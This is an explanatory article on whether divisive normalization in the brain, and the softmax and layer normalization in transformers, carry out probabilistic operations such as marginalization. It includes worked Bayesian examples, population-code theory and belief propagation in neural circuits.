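# Divisive normalization, softmax attention and layer normalization as implementations of probabilistic operations

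## Three kinds of division and the probabilistic operations they might perform

In divisive normalization, a neuron's output equals its input divided by the pooled activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists proposed it in the early 1990s to explain why the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex level off as image contrast increases, and they have since found the same pattern in the retina, in hearing and in the fruit fly's sense of smell. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, contain two similar divisions. The softmax function is part of their attention mechanism, and layer normalization rescales the network's activity to keep it at a steady size.

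Brains and language models both have to act on incomplete evidence, and probability theory gives rules for doing so consistently. Several researchers have therefore proposed that one or another of these divisions performs a probabilistic operation. Whether such a proposal holds depends on which operation is meant, what the division's inputs represent, and how strictly we define "implements".

### Multiplying, summing and dividing

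*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) identifies two computations as fundamental to probabilistic inference. The product rule gives the probability that $a$ and $b$ both hold by multiplying the probability of $b$ by the probability of $a$ given $b$: $p(a,b) = p(a \mid b)\,p(b)$. The sum rule gives the probability of $a$ alone by adding up the joint probabilities over every value of $b$: $p(a) = \sum_b p(a,b)$. Using the sum rule to remove a variable is called marginalization.

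Suppose an observer has to judge whether a faint line tilts left or right, without knowing whether the contrast of the image is high or low. Contrast is a nuisance variable, because it affects the signal but isn't what the observer has to judge. Before the signal arrives, each of the four combinations of tilt and contrast has probability 0.25. The observer also knows how probable the signal would be under each combination, say 0.40 for a left tilt at high contrast, 0.04 for left at low, 0.24 for right at high and 0.32 for right at low. By the product rule, multiplying each of these by 0.25 gives the joint probability of that combination and the signal.

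| | High contrast | Low contrast | Sum over contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tilt | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Right tilt | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Sum over tilt | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Marginalizing over contrast gives the last column. Its two upper entries add up to 0.25, the overall probability of receiving this signal. Dividing each by that total makes them add up to 1, with 0.44 for left and 0.56 for right. This is the posterior, the distribution over the unknown given the observation. The whole procedure is Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid o) = p(o \mid z)\,p(z)/p(o)$, for an unknown $z$ and an observation $o$.

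The observer could use a simpler method and assume that contrast is high, since that is more probable (0.16 against 0.09), then look only at the first column. That gives *left* a probability of 0.10/0.16, or about 0.63. This plug-in estimate favours the opposite answer from the full calculation because it ignores the low-contrast case, in which nearly all the probability is on the right. The numbers are invented to make the two methods disagree. In many realistic situations the methods nearly agree, and then it is hard to tell from behaviour which one a system uses.

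Division enters this calculation only in the last step, and marginalization itself is a sum. Division can therefore carry out marginalization only if the system does not store probabilities directly. In a linear probabilistic population code, for instance, the log of the posterior is a linear function of the neurons' spike counts. Neurons can then multiply probabilities by adding spikes, which is easy for them. Summing probabilities is harder, and Haefner and colleagues list divisive normalization among the nonlinear steps it requires.

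### The formula from neuroscience

In its standard form, divisive normalization gives the response $R_j$ of neuron $j$ as

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

$D_j$ is the neuron's drive, usually a weighted sum of its inputs before normalization. The index $k$ runs over the normalization pool, the group of neurons whose drives go into the denominator. The exponent $n$ amplifies strong drives relative to weak ones and averages about 2 in the visual cortex. The factor $\gamma$ scales the responses. The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and sets how strong the pooled drive must be for the division to have much effect. When the pooled sum equals $\sigma^n$, the pool's total response is half of $\gamma$.

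The neurons that make up the pool vary from one brain area to another. In the visual cortex, the pool typically includes cells that prefer other orientations and neighbouring positions. A pattern that evokes no response from a cell by itself can therefore still suppress the cell's response to a pattern it prefers.

In every brain case, the formula is a fit to recorded responses, and the circuit behind it remains in dispute. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* reviews the candidate mechanisms. An early proposal was shunting inhibition, in which inhibitory inputs make the cell's membrane leakier. On its own, however, shunting inhibition turned out to subtract from firing rates instead of dividing them. Balanced changes in excitation and inhibition can produce a division, and some recent experiments suggest that feedforward input alone accounts for the effect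 in the primary visual cortex. A transformer's code specifies the division explicitly, so its implementation is not in dispute.

### The two formulas from transformers

A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token's residual stream to another's, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately.

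Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the version of attention that transformers use. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of the token doing the reading meets the key of every token it may read from, and the match between the two determines how much of that token's value comes across:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

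The scores $s_j$ are dot products divided by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors. The middle expression is the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The resulting attention weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to one. The softmax pools over context tokens. In a language model, these are the current token and the ones before it, because a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity.

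If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the original model's 64-dimensional keys, typical unscaled scores would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax to extremes where almost no gradient is left for learning. The scaling divides the scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, which brings their typical size back to about 1.

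A second softmax, at the end of the network, turns the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, into probabilities for the next token. Interpreting these outputs as probabilities is uncontroversial because the training loss evaluates them as probabilities. The loss does not evaluate the attention weights this way, so whether they are probabilities of anything is an open question that the softmax formula alone cannot settle.

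Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, who wanted faster training, especially for recurrent networks. For a vector $x$ with $d$ features it computes

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{s} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own features, and $g_i$ and $b_i$ are a learned gain and bias for each feature. (This gain is a fixed parameter, unlike the gain of a neural population, which means its overall level of activity on a given occasion.) In a transformer the pool is the features of one token, 512 of them in the original model, and other tokens play no part.

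Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, removed mean subtraction from LayerNorm. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the features, $y_i = g_i x_i / \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}$, and equals LayerNorm without the bias when the features average to zero.

The effect of normalization also depends on where it is applied. The 2017 transformer normalized the residual stream after each addition. In the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, each layer starts by normalizing only its own copy of the stream. The stream itself keeps its accumulated length, but no layer receives that length directly.

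### Doubling the input

These formulas are closely related. The neuroscience formula becomes the softmax when the drive is $e^{s_j}$ and $n=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma=0$. The squared output of RMSNorm, without the learned gain, is divisive normalization with $n=2$, $\sigma=0$ and $\gamma=d$. Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote layer normalization and divisive normalization as one general expression whose versions differ in what they pool over and in whether $\sigma$ is zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the pool's mean before dividing, which the standard neural formula does not do, as *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) points out.

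The three formulas look similar but behave very differently. The table below shows the output of each formula for the numbers (2, 1, 0), for those numbers doubled, and for the original numbers with 5 added to each. Divisive normalization uses $n=2$ and $\gamma=\sigma=1$, and the learned gains are left at one and the biases at zero.

| Formula | Pools over | Input (2, 1, 0) | Doubled (4, 2, 0) | Plus five (7, 6, 5) |
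|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | Neurons | 0.67, 0.17, 0 | 0.76, 0.19, 0 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.23 |
| Softmax | Context tokens | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| LayerNorm | Features of one token | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| RMSNorm | Features of one token | 1.55, 0.77, 0 | 1.55, 0.77, 0 | 1.16, 0.99, 0.83 |

Responses under divisive normalization saturate as the input grows. Doubling the input raises the first response from 0.67 to 0.76, and further doublings bring it closer to its limit of 0.80. The first response stays four times the second.

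Softmax gets sharper when its scores are doubled. The ratio between any two weights depends on the difference between their scores, so doubling the scores squares the ratio. If the scores were log probabilities, doubling them would be the right response, for an observer with no prior preference, to receiving the same evidence again from an independent source. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. This also fits the probabilistic reading, as the tilt example shows. Softmax applied to the logs of 0.11 and 0.14 returns 0.44 and 0.56, and it returns the same pair if both numbers are first made ten times larger.

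Multiplying LayerNorm's input by a positive constant does not change its output, a property called scale invariance. Ba and colleagues prove this by showing that the mean and standard deviation are multiplied by the same constant, which cancels. Adding a constant to every feature also leaves the output unchanged. RMSNorm shares only the scale invariance. In practice programmers add a small number to the denominator, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes, so scale invariance fails for vectors very close to zero.

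The constant $\sigma$ explains the difference between the first row and the last two. Divisive normalization is also scale-invariant when $\sigma$ is zero, but a positive $\sigma$ preserves some information about the input's overall strength. That information can be useful. Ren and colleagues added a positive $\sigma$ to LayerNorm and reported better results in small image and language networks, though they did not test transformers.

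Scale invariance cannot fully explain why LayerNorm works, although Zhang and Sennrich concluded from their own experiments that it does. In their translation test, a network without normalization scored 21.7 on a standard quality measure, while LayerNorm reached 22.6 and RMSNorm 22.4, so subtracting the mean seems dispensable. But a network that divided by the vector's plain length scored 20.7, worse than no normalization, even though this division is just as scale-invariant and differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor.

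### What "implements" can mean

The weakest claim is *formal*, meaning that the formula can be rewritten as a probabilistic operation. Any list of positive numbers divided by its total has the form of a probability distribution, even if the numbers are companies' sales. A formal claim becomes interesting when it comes with assumptions, such as a model of how the data arise under which the scores going into a softmax are log joint probabilities. It is then a theorem about that model, but it doesn't show that a brain or a trained network meets the assumptions.

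A *behavioural* claim is stronger, because it requires the system's outputs to match the exact probabilistic answer. That answer depends on the model used to compute it, and Haefner and colleagues stress that the posterior follows from the brain's own model of the world, which may differ from how the world works. To avoid this problem, experimenters build tasks whose statistics they control. A good task includes cases like the tilt example, where a plug-in estimate and full marginalization give different answers.

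According to *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026), Colombo and Seriès argued in 2012 that experiments showing near-optimal human perception support Bayesian models as tools for predicting behaviour, but do not establish that the brain computes with probabilities, since other algorithms can produce identical behaviour. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) likewise find too little behavioural evidence that the brain carries uncertainty through every stage of perception, rather than computing it only when making a decision.

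The strictest claim, the *causal* one, is that quantities inside the system stand for the right probabilities and that changing them changes the output as the probabilistic calculation predicts. Haefner and colleagues require something close to this in their definition of a neural representation of probability. There must be a mapping from neural activity to distributions, and the computations that follow must respect both the mapping and the rules of probability. Without the second requirement, the retina would count, because anyone can get a distribution from its output by applying Bayes' rule.

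For artificial networks, researchers have turned this idea into a procedure called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its theory. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal quantity from the second run into the first, and compares the result with the hypothesized algorithm's output after the same swap. Suppose a network judging tilt seems to store the joint probability 0.08 for "right tilt, low contrast". If the experimenter replaces it with 0.02 from another image, then under the hypothesized algorithm the network's probability for "right" should fall from 0.14/0.25, or 0.56, to 0.08/0.19, or 0.42. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, treats each match as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

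Swap experiments can mislead even when many of their results match the theory. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A search for internal features can blend this neuron with the direction that controls verb number. Swapping the blend between sentences then makes it look as though gender decides between "is" and "are", which it never does in the model. The researchers also found such spurious features in real pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition, using only linear mappings. If the mapping is unrestricted, any network can be made to match any algorithm. A swap experiment therefore provides the strongest evidence when the theory being tested specifies in advance which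 quantity represents which probability, so that the experimenter has no mapping to search for.

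## Changing coordinates: marginalization by a quadratic nonlinearity and division

Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011), in *Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization*, propose a theory of the brain that fixes such a mapping in advance by giving particular weighted sums of spike counts a probabilistic meaning. If spike counts vary from trial to trial in the right way, a network can perform several common marginalizations by multiplying its inputs and dividing by their pooled activity. Latham (2011), in *How to throw away information optimally*, describes marginalization as a way of discarding information. For example, to recognize a person from the activity of the retina, the brain has to discard information about pose, clothes and lighting.

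The simplest case is a change of coordinates. Activity in the retina depends on where an object lies relative to the direction of gaze. Turning the head towards the object requires its position relative to the head, which is its position relative to gaze plus the position of the eye in its socket. The brain is uncertain about both of these positions, but it needs only their sum to turn the head. Two earlier papers from overlapping groups had supplied the parts of the solution, one a statistical use for division and the other a code in which adding spikes amounts to adding evidence.

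### Division that sharpens a single estimate

Deneve, Pouget and Latham (1998), in *Divisive Normalization, Line Attractor Networks and Ideal Observers*, simulated a patch of visual cortex as a grid of units. Each unit has a preferred orientation and a preferred spatial frequency (how fine a striped pattern is). A stimulus produces a noisy hill of activity on the grid, centred near the units that prefer it. The network then repeats the following step, in which $o_i$ is the activity of unit $i$:

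$$u_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,o_k, \qquad o_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{u_i^2}{S + \mu \sum_k u_k^2}$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ blur the activity across units with similar preferences, $S$ is a constant, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the division. Blurring averages out noise but widens the hill, and squaring narrows it. The division prevents repeated squaring from increasing activity indefinitely and weakens the effect of contrast. After enough repetitions, the hill becomes smooth and stops changing, and the position of its peak is the network's estimate of the stimulus.

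The researchers compared the variance of this estimate with the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can reach. The network's variance was 16.6% above the bound when the noise had fixed variance, and 8.8% above it when the noise variance equaled the mean, which is closer to recordings from cortex. A standard simple method, the population vector, averages the units' preferred values weighted by their activity. When it was applied directly to the noisy input, its variance was 3833% and 722% above the bound for the two kinds of noise, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the network's advantage, because the population vector performs poorly on a two-dimensional grid. With orientation alone and the more realistic noise, its variance was 108% above the bound, compared with 9% for the network.

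A network this close to the bound approximates maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the stimulus value that makes the observed activity most probable. Networks without division can also do this. Deneve and colleagues proved that, for small noise, any recurrent network whose stable states form a continuous line can come close to maximum likelihood if its tuning and connections meet a few conditions. Their formula predicted a variance 15% above the bound for the fixed-variance case, close to the simulated result.

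The network does not produce a posterior. Once it settles, a unit's response is zero below a threshold contrast and constant above it. Faint and vivid stimuli that exceed the threshold therefore produce hills of the same height, although a faint stimulus should leave more doubt about the orientation. Stopping after two or three repetitions gives more realistic contrast responses with almost no loss of accuracy, but the peak is still the only output in the theory. A network that also passes on uncertainty needs a way to encode it.

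### A code in which spikes add up as evidence

A cortical neuron gives a different number of spikes each time the same stimulus appears, and the variance of the count is roughly proportional to its mean. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, argued that this variability is what makes a population encode a probability distribution. If neurons fire independently with Poisson statistics, for which variance equals mean, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over a stimulus $s$ as

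$$p(s \mid \mathbf r) \propto p(s) \prod_i \frac{e^{-f_i(s)}\,f_i(s)^{r_i}}{r_i!}$$

Here $r_i$ is the spike count of neuron $i$ and $f_i(s)$ is its tuning curve, the mean count that stimulus $s$ evokes. The factorials do not depend on $s$. If the tuning curves cover the stimulus range evenly, their sum does not depend on $s$ either, and the exponential factors drop out. With a flat prior, what remains has the form

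$$p(s \mid \mathbf r) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf h(s)\cdot \mathbf r\big)$$

This is the linear probabilistic population code, or linear PPC. Each spike from neuron $i$ adds $h_i(s)$ to the log posterior at $s$. For independent Poisson neurons, $h_i(s)$ is $\log f_i(s)$.

When the posterior is Gaussian, two weighted sums of the spike counts describe it completely. Raju and Pitkow (2016), in *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes*, write it as

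$$p(s \mid \mathbf r) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r + s\,\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r\big), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r}{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r}$$

The projection $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r$ is therefore the precision, and $\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r$ is the precision times the mean. If the tuning curves are Gaussian with width $w$, and neuron $i$ prefers the value $s_i$, then $a_i = 1/w^2$ and $b_i = s_i/w^2$. Every spike adds the same amount of precision, and the posterior mean is the average of the neurons' preferred values, weighted by spike count. With tuning curves 2 degrees wide, each spike adds a precision of 1/4, so sixteen spikes whose preferred values average 10 degrees encode a Gaussian with mean 10 and precision 4.

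Suppose a second population receives an independent cue about the same position and fires four spikes averaging 5 degrees, for a precision of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two distributions, which in this code means adding the spike counts neuron by neuron. The result is 20 spikes averaging 9 degrees, with precision 5. This is the optimal combination, and the more reliable cue gets more weight without any neuron computing the weights. *Probabilistic inference in networks of spiking neurons* (Latham, 2010) points out that simple addition would not work with other kinds of noise. If spike counts had Gaussian noise whose variance did not follow the mean, the network would need a different weight for each cue, and the right weights would change from trial to trial with the reliability of the cues.

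Ma and colleagues worked out which kinds of variability allow the simple sum. For a general population, the slope of $\mathbf h$ satisfies $\mathbf h'(s) = \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf f'(s)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the spike counts. Raising the contrast raises the gain and makes the tuning curves proportionally steeper. If the covariances grow by the same factor, the two changes cancel and $\mathbf h$ does not depend on the gain. Beck and colleagues state the same requirement as two conditions that experimenters often observe in vivo. The Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's count divided by its mean, must stay constant as gain changes, and the tuning curves must be gain-invariant, meaning that contrast changes their height but not their shape. The Fano factor need not equal the Poisson value of 1, and Ma and colleagues cite cortical values from 0.3 to 1.8. The neurons can also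 be correlated, and fixed weighted sums can still combine evidence from populations with differently shaped tuning curves.

In the tilt example, the observer had to sum over high and low contrast. A linear PPC that meets these conditions can ignore contrast and still give the same answer as full marginalization, without division. The probability of the spikes is $\phi(\mathbf r, g)\exp(\mathbf h(s)\cdot\mathbf r)$, where $g$ is the gain, and only the second factor depends on the stimulus $s$. Averaging over an unknown gain that is independent of the stimulus changes only the first factor, so the posterior over $s$ stays the same.

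Real neurons do not add spike counts exactly, so Ma and colleagues also simulated integrate-and-fire neurons, which accumulate input currents and fire at a threshold. Two input layers of 1,008 neurons each projected to an output layer of 1,260. They gave the input layers slightly conflicting cues and varied both gains. The mean and variance decoded from the output closely matched the Bayesian values across the gains they tried, including when the two inputs had different tuning widths. They had adjusted the connections so that output rates were roughly linear in input rates. The simulation therefore shows that a biophysical network can perform the sum, but it does not explain how a brain would acquire the right connections.

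Divisive normalization has only a minor part in the 2006 theory. As evidence accumulated, the neurons would fire more and more until they saturated, so Ma and colleagues suggested normalization to keep them within range. Normalization would be nearly linear at low firing rates, where exact inference matters most, and would distort the sum only when little uncertainty remained.

### Adding two uncertain quantities

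Cue combination multiplies two distributions over one variable. A change of coordinates starts from distributions over two different variables, the eye-centred position $x$ and the eye position $y$, and asks about $z = x + y$. Many pairs give the same sum. A head-centred position of 15 degrees could be 10 plus 5, 9 plus 6 or 12 plus 3, and the probability of 15 has to include them all:

$$p(z \mid \mathbf r_x, \mathbf r_y) = \int p(x \mid \mathbf r_x)\;p(y = z - x \mid \mathbf r_y)\,dx$$

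For Gaussians the integral has a simple answer, because means add and variances add. The code, however, holds precisions. Let the first population encode precision $a_1$ and second parameter $b_1$ (precision times mean), and let the other encode $a_2$ and $b_2$. The variance of the sum is $1/a_1 + 1/a_2$, so the output population has to encode the precision

$$a = \frac{1}{1/a_1 + 1/a_2} = \frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

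The mean of the sum is $b_1/a_1 + b_2/a_2$. Multiplying it by the new precision gives the other parameter:

$$b = \frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1 + a_2}\left(\frac{b_1}{a_1} + \frac{b_2}{a_2}\right) = \frac{b_1 a_2 + b_2 a_1}{a_1 + a_2}$$

Both results are products of the two inputs divided by a sum of the inputs. The products are the quadratic nonlinearity in the theory of Beck and colleagues, and the sum is the divisor.

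Suppose the eye-centred position has mean 10 degrees and precision 4, and the eye position has mean 5 and precision 1. The table gives the result for this case and two variations.

| Quantity | Precision | Precision × mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-centred position (input) | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Eye position (input) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Head-centred position | 0.8 | 12 | 15 |
| Head-centred position, both inputs doubled | 1.6 | 24 | 15 |
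| Head-centred position, eye position fixed at 5 | 4 | 60 | 15 |

The last row is a plug-in estimate. Its mean is right, but its precision is five times too high because it leaves out the uncertainty about the eye. An experimenter who only asked where the object was could not tell the two methods apart, but they give different results when the brain combines the estimate with another cue. If a sound places the same object at 20 degrees with precision 0.8, the marginalized estimate and the sound get equal weight, and the combined estimate is 17.5 degrees. The plug-in estimate would outweigh the sound and give about 15.8 degrees.

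Doubling the activity of both input populations doubles $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The numerators become four times as large and the denominators twice as large, so the output doubles too. The mean stays at 15 while the precision rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The division therefore preserves gain, which is necessary if a population's gain is to represent certainty. *A Biologically Realistic Model of Saccadic Eye Control with Probabilistic Population Codes* (2012) calls maintaining the right gain in the output a key part of marginalization in neural circuits.

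In the standard formula for divisive normalization, the drives and the pool have the same exponent, so responses level off when every input grows. Here the numerator has two factors of activity and the denominator only one, so responses keep growing. Recordings of the usual saturation with contrast therefore support division in cortex, but not this particular combination of a squared numerator and an unsquared denominator. Responses here saturate when only one input grows. For example, if only the eye-centred position becomes more precise, the head-centred precision cannot exceed the precision of the eye position, which is 1.

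### From the formula to a network

The equations above relate parameters, whereas a network has to turn spikes into spikes. In his 2010 talk on the joint work with Beck and Pouget, Latham built the output activity directly from the two results:

$$\mathbf r_z = \frac{\mathbf a}{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf a}\;\frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1+a_2} \;+\; \frac{\mathbf b}{\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf b}\;\frac{b_1 a_2 + b_2 a_1}{a_1+a_2} \;+\; \mathbf c\,f(\mathbf r_x,\mathbf r_y)$$

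with $a_1 = \mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r_x$, $b_1 = \mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r_x$, and likewise for the other population. The vectors $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ are at right angles to one another. Projecting the output onto $\mathbf a$ therefore recovers the new precision, and projecting it onto $\mathbf b$ recovers the new second parameter. The last term is activity that neither projection picks up, so it can take any value without changing the encoded posterior. Many different patterns of firing are then equally correct, which makes the theory harder to test on single neurons.

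In terms of spike counts, each numerator is a weighted sum of products of one count from each population, and the denominator is a weighted sum of all the counts. Latham placed these operations in an intermediate layer, using the layout of a 2001 network by Deneve and colleagues. The layer is a two-dimensional sheet on which each unit combines one eye-centred neuron with one eye-position neuron. A stimulus and an eye position together produce a hill of activity at the matching point of the sheet. Output neurons collect input from all the units whose preferred positions have the same sum, a step that corresponds to the integral. In the 2001 network, recurrent connections cleaned up the hill. In the new analysis, they must also make its amplitude scale as the product of the two inputs divided by their summed activity. Without the division, the amplitude would grow with the product, and the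 output would signal far too much certainty at high gain.

The network in this derivation is deterministic. Latham argued that if the neurons were sufficiently uncorrelated, using real spikes instead of smooth rates would lose little information, and the loss would be inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

Is the division needed because of marginalization, or because of the code? Latham answered with a different imaginary code, in which one projection of the activity gives the mean and another gives the variance. Both quantities add when $x$ and $y$ add, so the optimal network for a change of coordinates would be $\mathbf r_z = \mathbf r_x + \mathbf r_y$, with no product and no division. The cost would turn up in cue combination. Two cues with means $m_1, m_2$ and variances $v_1, v_2$ combine into

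$$v = \frac{v_1 v_2}{v_1 + v_2}, \qquad m = \frac{m_1 v_2 + m_2 v_1}{v_1 + v_2}$$

which is the coordinate-change formula again, with variances where the precisions were. A code can make one of the two operations a plain sum, and the other then needs the division. So division implements marginalization in this theory only because the spikes count precision. Latham took the brain's apparent preference for the precision code as a probable clue to which computations it evolved for, while admitting that the group had not yet made sense of the clue.

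### Tracking, reaching and smelling

Beck and colleagues list causal reasoning, visual search, decision making and object recognition among the tasks that involve marginalization. They claim near-optimal performance for a wide range of tasks. In the keynote abstract, Latham names three worked examples, including sensorimotor transformation and visual tracking.

In its simplest form, tracking is also a sum. The new position of an object equals its old position plus an unknown movement. Let the movement have mean zero and a fixed precision $q$, and let $a$ be the precision of the old estimate. Marginalizing over the old position leaves a prediction with precision $aq/(a+q)$, and the second parameter becomes $bq/(a+q)$. Both are the old parameters times $q/(q+a)$. A network can therefore make the prediction by scaling every neuron's spike count by the same factor:

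$$r_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{q\,r_j}{q + \mathbf a\cdot\mathbf r}$$

With equal weights in the pool, this is the standard formula for divisive normalization with exponent 1. Here the constant $\sigma$ is the number of spikes that would encode a precision equal to that of the movement. With tuning curves 2 degrees wide and $q = 2$, $\sigma$ is 8. The exponent of 1 does not fit so well, since the exponent is usually higher in visual cortex.

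In the same model, division also limits how precision grows over time. Suppose each glimpse of the object brings new evidence of precision 1, which the network adds to its prediction. With $q = 2$, the precision after successive glimpses is 1, 1.67, 1.91 and 1.98, and it approaches 2. A network that only added spikes, as if the object stood still, would reach 1, 2, 3 and 4 and continue to grow. Ma and colleagues had worried about this accumulation and proposed normalization to keep neurons within their range. For a moving object, the division that limits the activity is part of the correct calculation, because old evidence about the object's position becomes less informative.

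Most functions and distributions are not linear and Gaussian, and then no exact network is available. Latham's approach was to keep the architecture and fit its weights. Each output neuron computes

$$r_i^{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{jk} w_{ijk}\,r_j r_k}{\alpha_i + w_i\sum_j a_j r_j}$$

where the $r_j$ are the spike counts of all the input neurons and the $w$, $\alpha$ and $a$ are adjustable. The fitting procedure minimizes the mismatch between the exact posterior and the one that the output encodes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. One restriction is essential. A network could lose nothing by copying both inputs to its output, but then it would not have marginalized anything. Latham therefore required a "pure code", a linear PPC for the variable of interest alone.

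The first test was an arm with two joints. Two populations encode the joint angles, and the output has to encode the direction of the hand from the shoulder, which depends nonlinearly on both angles and on the lengths of the two segments. The fitted network lost about 5% of the information the inputs carried about that direction.

The second test was a simplified model of smell. Each odour is either present or absent and has a concentration, and each type of receptor responds to a weighted sum of the concentrations of the odours present. The network has to compute, for each odour separately, the probability that it is present. With $k$ possible odours, the exact answer for one of them is a sum over the $2^{k-1}$ combinations of the others, and every term contains an integral over $k$ concentrations. For four odours, that means eight four-dimensional integrals. The network fitted to this case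 lost about 2% of the information. At the time of the talk, work on hundreds of odours, a more realistic number, was still in progress. The result for four odours is weak evidence that the approach would work for hundreds, since each additional odour doubles the number of combinations.

Both percentages come from networks whose weights the researchers optimized against the exact posterior. The formal result and the simulations show that products and a division can approximate these marginalizations, but not that any brain area uses these operations to do so. Latham told the audience to expect "no deep insights into how the brain works". He listed three open questions, which were what code the brain uses, what class of networks is right and how a brain could learn the weights.

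### The same division among hundreds of variables

The examples so far have one output variable and a few inputs. Perception usually involves many variables that constrain one another, such as the orientations of neighbouring pieces of an edge. Raju and Pitkow extended the theory to such cases, starting from the general formula for two Gaussian variables. Let the joint distribution of $x_s$ and $x_t$ be

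$$p(x_s, x_t) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\theta_1 x_s^2 - \theta_2 x_s x_t - \tfrac12\theta_3 x_t^2 + \theta_4 x_s + \theta_5 x_t\big)$$

The coefficient $\theta_2$ describes how strongly the variables depend on each other. Integrating over $x_t$ leaves a Gaussian over $x_s$ with

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\theta_1\theta_3 - \theta_2^2}{\theta_3}, \qquad \text{precision} \times \text{mean} = \frac{\theta_4\theta_3 - \theta_2\theta_5}{\theta_3}$$

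The numerator again contains products, and the denominator is a single unsquared term. The precision can be written as $\theta_1 - \theta_2^2/\theta_3$, where $\theta_2^2/\theta_3$ is the precision lost by not knowing $x_t$. If $x_t$ were known exactly, the precision would be $\theta_1$, which is the value a plug-in estimate would give.

The change of coordinates is a special case in which $x_s$ is the head-centred position and $x_t$ is the eye position. Substituting $x = z - y$ into the two input distributions gives $\theta_1 = a_1$, $\theta_2 = -a_1$, $\theta_3 = a_1 + a_2$, $\theta_4 = b_1$ and $\theta_5 = b_2 - b_1$. With the numbers from the table, these are 4, −4, 5, 40 and −35. The precision is $4 - 16/5 = 0.8$ and the second parameter is $40 - 140/5 = 12$, as before.

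For many variables, computing every marginal directly is usually infeasible. The belief propagation algorithm breaks the work into local steps. Each variable is a node in a graph, and a link joins any two variables that depend on each other directly. Each node sends each neighbour a message, which is a distribution over the neighbour's value. The node computes this message by multiplying its own evidence by its incoming messages and marginalizing out its own variable. The resulting marginals are exact if the links form a tree and approximate if they contain loops.

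The algorithm is awkward for neurons to implement because each node must send a different message to each neighbour, and a neuron cannot readily send different signals to its many targets. The messages must differ because the message from A to B has to exclude the information that came from B, or B's evidence would be counted twice. Raju and Pitkow note that some earlier neural models did not address this problem, and that the double counting made the algorithm much less powerful.

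Raju and Pitkow used an equivalent form of the algorithm, tree-based reparameterization, which has no messages. The network keeps a current distribution for every variable and every linked pair. To update a variable, it marginalizes each pair that includes the variable, using the formula above, and compares the result with the variable's current distribution. It treats only the differences as new evidence, and it can add them across neighbours because the parameters are logarithmic. It then revises the distributions of the pairs to match. Each update needs both old and new values, so Raju and Pitkow gave the network a second copy of its parameters that changes 20 times more slowly than the first.

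In simulations with up to 400 variables, on square grids and on smaller, densely connected graphs, the network reached almost the same answers as standard belief propagation. Its means and covariances also closely matched those of the true marginals. On a grid of 25 variables, the researchers added noise to the activity, with a standard deviation one tenth that of each signal. The results stayed close to the true values even with one neuron per parameter, and improved with five.

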